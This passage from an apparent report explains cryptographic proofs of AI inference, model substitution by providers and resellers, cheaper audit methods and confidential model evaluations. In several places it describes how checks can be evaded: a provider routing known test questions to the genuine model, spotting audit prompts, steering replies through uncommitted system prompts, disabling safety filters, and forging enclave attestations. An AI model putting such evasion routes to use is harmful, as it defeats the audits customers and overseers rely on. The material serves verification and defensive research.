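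The proof relies on an error-correcting code and hashes. The prover treats its record of the computation as points on polynomials and calculates many more points on them, which is called Reed-Solomon coding. If the code doubles the length of a record, the encodings of two records that differ in even one place will differ in at least half of their positions, because two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. The prover then hashes the encoded record into a tree with a single hash at the top, which fixes the value at every position. Further hashes select random positions, and the prover must reveal the values there, so even a single error in the record is hard to hide.

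This design is why the proofs take up megabytes. A cheater can also submit something that is not quite a valid encoding, so each check is less likely to catch cheating than the simple argument suggests. Solberg gives the figures for Sable, whose code doubles the length of the data. Its prover reveals values at 153 random places, which together reduce a cheater's chance of success to about 1 in 2^73, and a computational puzzle makes each attempt take about a billion times more computation. At each place, the prover reveals four numbers from each of about 32,600 columns. At four bytes per number, that is 80 MB, more than half of Sable's smallest proof.

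FlashProve's proofs are smaller and also hide the weights, but one commitment can hide them for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, the provider has to commit again after about 16.5 million requests.

### What the speed and the overhead measure

A batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, so a customer waits nearly four minutes for a proof even though the average speed is high, at 110 tokens a second. If the luggage loader from the airport example ran on a model of this size and needed a proof before each movement, it would spend almost all its time waiting.

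Most of the 110 tokens per second are input. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. The proof for each batch of 24,576 tokens therefore certified 24 new ones, or about one every nine seconds. The researchers also tested a policy that checks every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This is plausible because the prover has to run the model over the whole text either way.

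*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) puts the proofs at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. For the baseline, Anthropic measured only how long the same model took to process prompts in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with 8-bit floating-point numbers on eight H100s. Per GPU, FlashProve took about 72 times as long across the runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

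A language model processes a prompt much faster per token than it writes a reply, because the GPU handles all the prompt's tokens together. In Solberg's serving program for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 seconds, or about 0.3 milliseconds per token, while each generated token takes 37 milliseconds. Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens, 16 of them generated, takes 50 times as long as the inference. If the model had generated 512 of the 4,096 tokens, the inference would have taken about 20 seconds and the ratio would have been below 5. Real services generate replies to many customers at once, which narrows the gap in time per token, so their ratio would lie somewhere between these two ratios.

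Single proofs are already cheap. Solberg calculates that, if his GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and one of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. If an H100 rented for the same price, the 223 seconds FlashProve takes per batch would cost about 15 cents, or 0.6 cents per request.

Customers also need bandwidth and processor time to check the proofs. A firm that sends 10,000 requests a day would download 188 GB of FlashProve proofs. Checking each one takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, or about 58 hours of processor time a day in total, which three processor cores could handle. Solberg proposes to shrink Sable's proofs by generating a second, short proof that the verifier would accept the first. He estimates that the first layer of this would add about 10 percent to the work, but he has built only one component of it.

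### The limits of the prototype

Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress", and its code repository calls FlashProve an unmaintained research artifact. Ticong notes that the company has not announced any use of it in its commercial Claude services. Infobae lists the restrictions that the technical report acknowledges:

- **Length.** The prompt and the reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text. Conversations with chatbots are often much longer.
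- **Type of model.** The system works only for mixture-of-experts models. It could not prove a reply from Qwen2.5-32B, in which every token uses all the weights.
- **Arithmetic and word choice.** The proof covers the integer model and deterministic decoding, in which the model's choice of words involves no chance. Most chatbots use floating-point arithmetic and pick at random among likely words.
- **Architecture.** The proof hides the weights but not the model's structure, such as its size and number of experts. Some companies treat those as trade secrets.
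- **Timing.** The time a proof takes to generate might reveal something about the weights, and this version has no protection against that. The zero-knowledge theorem concerns the contents of a proof, so it doesn't rule out such a leak.
- **Software.** The theorems in Lean cover a slow reference verifier. The fast C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof, but Anthropic has no formal guarantee that the two always agree.

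Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the researchers stated the main security guarantees as theorems that a computer could check. People still have to read the theorems' Lean statements to confirm that they express the right guarantees, as Gunton's examination of SP1 showed.

### Why 192 ordinary replies failed

The restriction to integer arithmetic has a surprisingly large effect. Anthropic's researchers used the integer model to score 192 stored replies that ordinary floating-point inference had produced, without generating a full proof for each one. None of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

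A reply can fail the check even if it is good and came from the right model. A language model scores every possible next token, and the top two scores are often almost equal. Suppose the floating-point model scores "begin" at 14.02 and "start" at 14.01, while rounding in the integer model changes these to 13.98 and 14.03. The floating-point model then writes "begin" where the integer model would have written "start". Either word is fine, but under a strict check one such difference fails the whole reply.

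Small differences add up quickly over a reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of Wikipedia text. If each position of a reply had an independent 6.8 percent chance of a mismatch, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout about once in 1,100 cases, and the expected number of matches among 192 replies would be 0.17. A model's own replies may contain fewer close calls than Wikipedia articles, but even at a 3 percent mismatch rate, a reply of 300 tokens would match about once in 9,000 cases. If the service also picks words at random, it will sometimes choose the second-best word, which makes a complete match even rarer.

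A provider therefore cannot add strict proofs to its present service, but it could serve the integer model instead. Solberg compared the speed of an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with that of an 8-bit floating-point version in a widely used serving program. With one customer at a time, the integer model was slightly faster, generating 27.5 tokens a second against 25.3. With 32 customers at once, it generated text at 79 percent of the other version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process prompts. This moderate loss of speed comes on top of the loss of accuracy described earlier.

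The alternative is a looser check, such as FlashProve's optional policy that lets a reply deviate from the integer model's top choices. Such a check allows for honest rounding, but a provider might also use the permitted deviations to steer a reply or to serve a slightly different model. How much a provider could change this way depends on the policy, and a customer who sees only "verified" would not know which policy the provider used.

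### Speeds that do not compare

The figures in the table measure different things, so they do not establish a ranking with FlashProve first. Some published claims about speed are even harder to compare.

Model size is one reason. FlashProve's model, Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, but each token uses only 16 billion of them. Sable's model, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32.5 billion, and each token uses them all. Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. He gets 0.56 trillionths of a second for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable, so they are about equally fast. If he had counted all of Maverick's parameters, FlashProve would have looked about 25 times faster. On a small mixture-of-experts model, Sable is 6 to 11 times slower than FlashProve by this measure, partly because it has to commit to and process all the weights, including those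 that no token uses.

FlashProve also hides the model's weights, which takes extra work that Sable does not do. Proving time depends on the length of the text too, because a transformer, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots, relates each token to every earlier one. A text of 16,384 tokens has four times as many such pairs as four texts of 4,096, and Sable's proof of the long text took 1.57 times as long as its proof of the four short ones.

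Developers also choose the baseline for an overhead ratio. Sable takes 50 times as long as Solberg's serving program for the same model, but about 90 times as long as the faster 8-bit version. On the small mixture-of-experts model, the ratio is only 17, mainly because Solberg's program generates text slowly with that model. When he compares the same proof with prompt processing alone, the ratio rises to 41.

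Companies sometimes advertise the speed of one component. Polyhedra's "over 2000X" improvement, reported in The Block's *Polyhedra Sets Sights on Ethereum Roadmap & ZKML*, applies to part of the sumcheck protocol and compares a GPU with a single thread of a server processor. For one of the two number systems tested, the gain was about 1,000-fold. If the processor could use 40 threads without any loss of efficiency, the best-case gain would fall from 2,800-fold to about 70-fold. The gain for a complete proof would be smaller still, because the other parts would not speed up. If the component takes 80 percent of the total time, even an infinitely fast GPU would make the whole proof only five times faster. Polyhedra nevertheless said it had unlocked the potential of these proofs for "mass adoption".

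Some published speeds are estimates. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves language models layer by layer, calls its GPU speed a directional, order-of-magnitude estimate and does not claim to have achieved it. Published figures can also contain arithmetic errors. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article on Attestable's launch and the published numbers, found that one paper gives a ratio of 1,000 for two figures, 0.6 and 0.008, that differ by a factor of 75.

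Many reported speedups come partly from faster hardware. Solberg reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, a 2024 system that proved a 13-billion-parameter model, but his GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores and runs at a higher clock speed. He did not rerun FlashProve either, and took its figures from Anthropic. A fair test would run several systems on one machine with the same model and text, and count the same tokens.

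### Which doubts still hold

Even with these reservations, some sceptical claims are out of date. A single GPU can now produce proofs for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf on the same model, a gap too large for hardware differences alone to explain. According to the summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful. The summary also mentions Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype. FlashProve supports the feasibility claim for short texts, but nobody has yet tested the commercial claim by selling such proofs with a large commercial model.

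Other sceptics focused on cost. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) called the overhead of full proofs "prohibitive". One assessment from September 2026 still put the cost orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. This is no longer true for a single reply, since a customer with a contract or a medical question at stake might gladly pay a few cents for a proof, but it remains roughly right for proving every reply. A provider that uses 100 GPUs to process prompts would need 7,000 to 9,500 more to prove the same text with FlashProve. Proving one request in a hundred would take 70 to 95 more, which is why several researchers propose checking a random sample.

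Current systems also cannot yet prove long conversations. Sable ran out of memory on a 96 GB GPU when Solberg tried a text of 32,768 tokens. An AI agent reading 100,000 tokens of documents would create about 37 times as many pairs of tokens as Sable's longest proof covers. More GPUs and a different design might solve this. However, neither FlashProve nor Sable yet combines hidden weights with a text of even 4,096 tokens, so a company with a secret model and ordinary customers cannot use either system as published.

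## Checking which model answered

A proof of inference can show customers whether their answers came from the model they ordered. Its value depends on how often another model answers instead and on whether a cheaper check would catch the substitution.

### Ways to substitute a model

Providers that secretly substitute one model for another usually do it to save money. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, comes in versions with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, and a provider that bills for the larger version while running the smaller one avoids most of the computing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this and several subtler forms of substitution. A provider can keep the advertised model but compress it more heavily, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The name on the bill is still technically correct, but the answers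 change. A provider may also move customers to a different version or a retrained variant without telling them.

A provider may switch models with good intentions, for example to a less busy one when the right one is overloaded. An honest provider can also deliver the wrong model's answers if an intruder or an employee has tampered with its server.

A dishonest provider can make substitution hard to detect by swapping the model on only some requests, or by watching for auditors. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends well-known test questions to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheap one.

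### Evidence that it happens

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024 with the weights Meta had published. For each of about 25 short texts, the test collects about ten continuations from the service and about ten from the original model. It then counts the positions at which two continuations of the same text have the same token. Suppose two continuations from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but one from each source agree at only 9. The test adds the averages for the two sources and subtracts twice the mixed average, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. A service running the original model would score close to zero. To see how large a score chance alone could produce, the auditor can shuffle the continuations between the two sets many times and recalculate the score each time.

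Of 31 combinations of provider and model, 11 failed the test. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, one or two would be expected to fail by chance. Some services differed more from Meta's model than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test cannot show the cause of a difference. Compression, further training, a hidden watermark in the text or a mistake in the sampling settings would all produce one, so the result is good evidence that customers did not get the published model but weak evidence of fraud.

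In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They attract people who live in countries the developers do not serve or who cannot afford the official price. The resellers' addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

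The researchers sent a fixed set of questions to eight models through each of three popular resellers and compared the answers with a library of known models' answers. Eleven of the 24 combinations, or 45.83 percent, matched the wrong model. These failures are not all alike:

- Four matched a small open model from a different developer. Requests for GPT-5 through two of the resellers, for example, produced answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B.
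- Three involved DeepSeek models. In two of these, customers who requested the reasoning model apparently got the one that answers without reasoning.
- Four matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0. Nobody saves money that way, so a version change or an error in the fingerprint is more likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on six services they had set up with known models. It wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At those rates, chance would account for less than one of the eleven failures, but the trial covered only three types of substitution. The researchers treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof, and do not extend the result to the other 14 resellers.

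Both studies used the developers' own weights or services as the baseline, so neither provides evidence that a leading developer has given its direct customers a different model from the one they requested. The evidence of substitution is strongest for anonymous resellers, who also have the least reason to adopt proofs.

A service can pass a check of its model's identity and still give much less accurate answers. All three resellers appeared to serve the right model when customers asked for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam was 83.82 percent through Google's service but about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

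### The weights and the deployed system

A proof of inference would reveal most model substitutions, because a smaller model, a more heavily compressed copy or a different version would not match the published commitment. Customers need to keep the old commitment to notice a version change, because the provider can publish a new one under the same model name.

Customers, however, use a deployed system, which combines the model with its instructions, filters, tools and settings. Anera Labs, a firm that finances companies running AI models, points out that two providers can advertise the same model and still differ in how much of a long document it reads, how much reasoning it may do, and which requests they send elsewhere.

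The provider's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, are the hardest part to pin down. A proof concerns the exact text that the model received, which usually includes a system prompt that the provider would like to keep secret. A natural way to hide it is to prove this statement:

> I know weights W, randomness r and instructions s such that C = Commit(W; r) and y = M_W(s, x).

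This statement lets the provider choose a new s for every request. The provider could set s to "Reply with exactly the following sentence", followed by whatever it wanted the customer to read. The committed model would probably comply, and the proof would pass. To prevent this, the provider has to also publish a commitment to s and prove that it used the committed instructions. An auditor could then read them once, and customers would notice any change.

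The proofs still pass if a provider switches off the filter that blocks dangerous replies, because the unfiltered reply is exactly what the model produced. To check that the filter ran, customers would also need one of the guardrail proofs described earlier.

A provider may also announce that a second model will answer certain requests. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case in which Anthropic intervened in the behaviour of its model Claude Fable at the time of answering without telling users. After a public outcry, the company switched to an intervention that users can see, in which another model, Opus 4.8, answers any request that a classifier flags as being about the development of frontier language models. A proof of inference would have exposed the original intervention if it altered the weights or the calculations, but not if it worked through hidden instructions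 that the proved statement did not specify. A proof could now confirm that Opus 4.8 wrote a given answer, but not that the classifier had a good reason to send the request there, unless the provider also proved the classifier's computation.

### A verified router and an unverified model

Checking which model answered is harder when the company that takes the request doesn't run the model. Many customers use a router, a service that chooses among models from several companies. In June 2026, Sakana AI released Fugu, a model with about 7 billion parameters that chooses a stronger model for each task and merges the results. Customers cannot see these choices. A dishonest router operator could charge for an expensive model, send the task to a cheap one and keep the difference.

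EigenCloud's *Orchestration Is the Moat. The Orchestrator Is Unverified* proposes a solution that uses the company's own product. The routing program runs in an enclave, which signs a receipt for each decision. The receipt contains the name of the chosen model and hashes of the input, the routing policy and the response. A customer can check that the approved program made the choice and that nobody forged the record.

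The receipt does not show which model the other company ran. Suppose a router sends 600 of a customer's 1,000 tasks to company A's best model, and company A secretly answers 60 of them with a cheaper one. All 1,000 receipts are valid, but 60 of the answers come from the wrong model. EigenCloud acknowledges this limit in a sales article: "You are attesting the conductor, not the pool it commands." The TEE.fail attack gives reason to doubt the same article's claim that even an attacker with physical access cannot extract the enclave's key.

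Closing the gap requires evidence from every company in the chain. With zkML, company A would attach a proof to its answer, and the router's receipt would record the commitment that the customer should check it against. If the router merged several answers into one, it would have to prove that step too. With enclaves, the router can refuse to use any provider that lacks an attestation. Phala's *attested routing* describes a gateway that does this. The documentation distinguishes between the models that the catalogue lists as available in an enclave and the provider that serves a request. A request for a listed model can fail if no attested provider is running it at the time.

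Even when a provider has been attested, the attestation does not by itself show which model produced a particular answer, because it describes a machine and its software, usually at one moment. A proposal posted in July 2026 at the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, would fill this gap with a signed receipt for each answer, tying the model's identity to the attestation and to hashes of the request and response. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

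### Checking a sample

Proving every answer is too expensive for a large service, but a random sample can expose a habit of substitution. If a provider substitutes a share f of its answers and a verifier checks n of them at random, the chance that the verifier sees only genuine ones is

> (1 − f)^n.

If a provider substitutes another model for a fraction f of its answers, the probability that n random checks all miss the substitution is (1 − f)^n. When f is 1 percent, 299 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one substitution. The number of checks needed for that probability is roughly 3 divided by f. It is 29 when f is 10 percent and 2,995 when f is 0.1 percent, regardless of the total number of answers.

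Proving a request with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as serving it, so proving one request in 1,000 adds 7 to 9.5 percent to the total GPU time. At that rate, 299 checks require 299,000 requests. A service that answers ten million requests a day reaches that number in about 43 minutes, but a firm that sends 1,000 a day would need 299 days. Small customers therefore need to pool their checks or pay for a higher checking rate.

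Checking only a sample of answers does not prevent the first substitutions. If a verifier checks each answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an average of 999 substituted answers will go undetected before the first one is caught, however far apart they are. This may be acceptable if the harm is a slightly worse summary, but not if one of those answers recommends a drug dose. For such requests, the customer should ask for a proof every time and wait for it before acting.

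The penalty can be small if a provider's only motive for cheating is to save on computing. By the earlier formula for deposits, a provider that saves half a cent on each fake answer and has one answer in 1,000 checked should stand to lose at least about five dollars for each fake caught. Losing a single customer would usually cost more. This calculation doesn't cover a provider that substitutes a model to mislead somebody, because that provider expects other gains.

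All of this assumes that the provider cannot tell in advance which answers a verifier will check. It must therefore fix its answers first, which it can do as follows:

1. The provider sends each answer and, at the end of the hour, publishes a single hash that fixes the whole list of requests and answers.
2. Each customer confirms that their own answer is on the list. Otherwise, the provider could leave out the substituted ones.
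3. A random number that nobody could have predicted selects the answers to check.
4. The provider generates proofs for the selected answers, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

The last rule matters because a cheating provider would otherwise blame a crash whenever the draw picked an answer from a substituted model. The draw should also cover all customers, because a provider that knows a certain customer never asks for proofs can substitute models for that customer with no risk.

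Sampling reduces the number of answers the provider has to prove, but the provider must still produce every answer with the integer model because it doesn't know which ones will be sampled. Otherwise, honest answers will fail the check, as the 192 stored replies did. Solberg measured a loss of about a fifth of the speed with the integer model, which on a busy service would cost the provider more than proving one request in 1,000.

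### Cheaper checks

Other methods can also reveal substitution, and most of them cost far less than a proof.

| Method | What it can catch | Cost | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on answers | Replacement of the whole model; light compression often escapes | Cents to a dollar per audit | Genuine answers for comparison |
| Recomputation | Any change that alters the answer | One more run per checked answer | Someone who has the weights and can repeat the run exactly |
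| Commitments to activations | Models whose internal values differ clearly | About 1 percent more computing in one test | Experiments on how models differ |
| Enclave | Changes to the software or weights that the attestation covers | Small | The chip maker and the security of the machine |
| Proof of inference | Any change to the committed weights | 70 to 95 times the serving cost | The proof software and the cryptography |

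Statistical tests are the only checks that work without the provider's cooperation. *NanoZK* and other papers about proofs tend to understate what these tests can do. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) detected substitution by cheaper models for a few cents, though *NanoZK* describes it as undetectable by users.

Miao and colleagues' test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. They ask a model 50 times to pick from a short list of, say, numbers or colours, and compare its choices with 1,000 answers from the official service. Suppose the official model picks red, green and blue 200, 300 and 500 times, while a reseller's model picks them 10, 30 and 10 times. If both samples came from the same model, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 1 in 75,000, according to a standard chi-squared test. They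 use five such questions and combine the five probabilities into one, using a method that gives heavy weight to a large difference on even a single question.

The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 current models. With 250 requests per audit, the test distinguished the substitutes from the genuine models, including models from the same family. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The researchers ran these trials on services they controlled and did not audit real resellers.

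The test is much weaker against a reseller that cheats carefully. If it substitutes 1 percent of its answers, two or three of the 250 will come from the wrong model, too few to stand out, while 299 proofs would probably expose it. A reseller can also recognise the odd questions about colours and pass them to the genuine model. Light compression is also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and all of them performed at about chance level. Asking the model its name is unreliable too, because Cai and colleagues could make other models claim to be Llama with one sentence in the system prompt.

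Miao and colleagues also found that changing the settings or the system prompt can make a service fail the test even when it runs the right model. This is a false alarm for an auditor who wants to know only about the weights, but it may be useful to a customer, because it reveals changes in the deployed system that a proof of inference does not detect. Statistical tests are therefore useful to a researcher choosing a reseller, or to a firm that wants early warning when its supplier changes something, as long as the test questions stay private. Passing the test shows only that the service behaved like the original during the audit.

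**Recomputation** is the simplest check when the weights are public. Anyone with enough hardware can run the same request and compare the answers, and rerunning one request in 1,000 adds about 0.1 percent to the computing. But ordinary inference doesn't repeat exactly. *EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by fixing the GPU type and making the software deterministic. The operator signs each request and answer and publishes them in an encrypted log. For a limited time, anyone watching can demand a rerun, which takes place inside an enclave. The enclave handles only disputed answers, but customers still have to trust it for those.

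Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol with two competing servers for verifiers who cannot rerun the model. If the servers disagree, the verifier uses repeated halving to find where their computations diverge. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. The verifier can then identify the correct output, provided one of the servers is honest.

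**Commitments to activations** bind the provider to its calculations before anyone checks them. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates between the prompt and the answer. In the main protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider hashes all the activations into a tree and publishes the top hash. The verifier then picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the values along them. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof, because the provider doesn't have to prove anything about the other activations.

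Checking only a sample of paths gives a weaker guarantee. If 1 percent of the possible paths contained an error that the verifier could recognise, opening 50 of them would catch it about 39 percent of the time. Ten such checks would raise the chance to more than 99 percent, so the method suits audits of a provider that answers many requests and would suffer if caught. It also assumes that different models leave clearly different activations. Experiments confirmed this for an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, and three kinds of attempted forgery failed, but a cleverer forgery might succeed. The method offers less protection against a lightly compressed copy that behaves almost the same as the original, because the argument concerns models that behave differently.

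Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, reduce the overhead further by checking only the layers that matter most to the answer. On LLaMA2, their scheme added 0.97 percent to the provider's computing time and 0.12 percent for the verifier, who does not need a GPU. The commitment is cryptographically strong, so a provider cannot change an activation after committing to it. But the check that the activations came from the right model is statistical and depends on which ones the verifier asks to see. *NanoZK*, which can also prove only selected layers, warns that a determined attacker could tamper with the unchecked layers and recommends checking some additional layers at random.

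Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems have built a similar system, CommitLLM, for models with public weights. It lets the provider keep its normal GPU software. This type of check is probably enough for a company that buys many answers from a public model under a contract with penalties.

Enclaves suit providers who want to keep the weights secret and customers who are willing to trust the hardware. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave-based inference, says its customers can verify on every request that the server is using a published set of weights. The company commits to the weights, binds the commitment to the server, and gives customers software to check it. Cai and colleagues also favour enclaves for services where a check on the text alone fails, although the provider has to agree to use them. Enclaves give little protection if the operator is careless with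 its keys. According to EigenCloud, somebody put the signing key of an Intel enclave in a public code repository in June 2026, and thieves used it to forge attestations and take about $1.7 million from Taiko, a blockchain project.

A proof of inference is worth the much greater computation it requires when the weights are secret, the customer cannot trust the operator's hardware, and a single false answer could do serious harm. Checking a sample of answers could miss the false one, and a statistical test shows only that the service usually behaves like the model it is said to run. These customers need a proof for the specific answer they received, and the proof must also cover the system prompt.

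## Testing a model without revealing the model or the test

A customer who confirms that the right model answered still relies on whoever tested that model. Outside testing of a secret model is awkward because the developer does not want to hand over the weights, and the tester does not want to hand over questions that the developer could use to prepare its next model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing from Google DeepMind's side in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that usually either the evaluators gave up their questions or the developer gave up its weights.

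A confidential evaluation may have to do three things:

- hide the weights from the evaluator
- hide the test questions from the developer
- show outsiders, who see neither, that the reported score is real.

A method can do one of these well and fail at another. The 2025 position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that existing methods are weakest at protecting the evaluator.

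A recent chemistry test shows why evaluators want to keep their questions secret. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built DualChem with the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 expert-written questions on chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale has tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The company keeps the questions out of circulation because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. If each question could be used only once, testing 30 models would have taken 18,000 questions.

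### A score with a proof attached

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove a model's score to outsiders. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and runs the model on a dataset as usual, recording each input and output. It then generates a proof for each output that it came from the model with that hash, and publishes the proofs together as an attestation. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights produce it.

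A plain bundle of proofs reveals every output, so outsiders can look for problems the developer didn't report, such as a face-recognition model doing worse on some groups. But a competitor could also train a copycat model on those outputs. The developer can instead prove the score and keep the outputs secret, which takes more computing and requires someone to check that the scoring circuit calculates the intended score.

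South and colleagues proved outputs from several small models with ezkl, the toolkit whose range checks were discussed earlier. The proving key in the table is a file that the prover needs in memory, and they found its size was the main limit on how large a model they could prove.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Proving key | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 KB | 0.01 s |
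| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 276 MB | 0.02 s |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 0.02 s |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 0.10 s |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 2.69 s |

At these speeds, proving the simple network's answers on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits would take about 50 minutes. Proving the language model's output took 46 minutes per token, so a test of 600 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 19 days on one machine, although the developer could split the work among several.

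Newer proof systems are much faster. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs for 600 short questions would take about an hour and a half on one GPU, for a model with 1.6 million times as many weights as that nanoGPT, and would cost about four dollars at the rental price assumed earlier. An outsider checking all of them would download about 11 GB and wait nearly three hours. Long answers are still a problem because of FlashProve's length limit.

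A proved score still depends on the test. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmarks, serve that model and pass every check. Luck and colleagues later exploited this weakness with known test data. Proofs made with ezkl also depend on random parameters that many volunteers generate together. The parameters are safe if at least one volunteer destroyed their secret contribution, but nobody can verify this.

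### Why the developer sees the questions

An ordinary proof of inference can hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the public, but it can't hide the questions from the developer. To prove that the model outputs y for question x, the developer has to run the model on x, so it has to know x.

South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, where the developer publishes only a hash of the dataset, which keeps the dataset secret from the public. They point out that a score on such a benchmark means little by itself, though it could show that a developer's new model beats its old one on the same hidden questions.

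Leaking an ordinary benchmark makes its future scores unreliable. Leaking questions about dangerous capabilities is worse, because they are expensive to write and may themselves contain sensitive information. As with any secret audit dataset, the evaluator can safely use them only once, even if the developer commits to its model first. Isaac and colleagues say that Google has long relied on contracts and on systems that do not log the prompts. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but the evaluator then has to trust the company it is testing to keep its promises.

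### Computing on questions that nobody can read

One way to hide the questions is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data. The evaluator encrypts a question, and the developer runs the model on it without being able to read it. Only the evaluator can decrypt the answer, and the weights stay with the developer. This method requires an enormous amount of computing.

Secure multi-party computation splits the calculation between parties instead. Suppose an applicant to the loan model has an income of 4. Numbers wrap around at 1009, as before, so the income can be split into two random-looking shares, 700 and 313, which add up to 1013 and wrap around to 4. Two servers each receive one share and multiply it by the model's weight, 2. The first gets 1400, which wraps around to 391, and the second gets 626. These results add up to 1017, which wraps around to 8, the correct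 product, and neither server has seen the income.

This was easy because both servers knew the weight. If the weight is secret too, each server has only a share of it, and the product includes terms that combine one server's share of the weight with the other's share of the income. Neither server can calculate those terms alone, so they must exchange masked messages at every layer of the model. For a large language model, this traffic becomes the main overhead. The servers' owners must also keep their shares from each other. In an evaluation, the developer could run one server and the evaluator the other, since each has good reasons to keep its shares private.

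Both methods keep the questions private, but South and colleagues note that neither gives the public a proof that the computation was correct. A developer working on encrypted questions could substitute a smaller model, and the evaluator would see only plausible answers.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, found a low-overhead way to catch that substitution when the provider cannot read the prompt. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and sets up the model's attention so that these tokens and the real prompt do not affect each other. The provider returns the model's scores for every position, and the user compares the scores at the three hidden positions with a list calculated in advance from the genuine model. With a 100-token prompt, a provider guessing the three positions would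 succeed about once in 177,000 attempts.

The scores are sensitive to small changes in the model. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, rerunning the genuine model changed the scores by a total of at most about 11. One further step of training changed them by at least 471, and compressing the weights to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499. The researchers recommend a cut-off of 15 to 20.

A provider that left out one random position would usually pass the check but save almost no work, while one that left out half of them would pass about one time in eight. A trusted party also has to prepare the list of correct scores. On a single pass of Llama-2-7B, a second version of the method, which uses split computation, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system in the comparison. Proof systems have since become much faster, so that advantage may be gone, but a proof would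 not have hidden the prompt.

The bigger limitation for confidential evaluation is that the method assumes public weights. A government institute with enough GPUs could download such a model and test it on its own machines. The method helps an evaluator who has secret questions but lacks the hardware to run the model. It does not cover a testing agency that needs to evaluate a company's secret model.

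### Enclaves and the first pilots

An enclave can do all three jobs with far less computation, if everyone trusts the hardware. The developer and the evaluator send the enclave encrypted files, and it runs the test and signs the result.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves on three standard tests, with 500 prompts each. Those enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits. The model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on the GPU.

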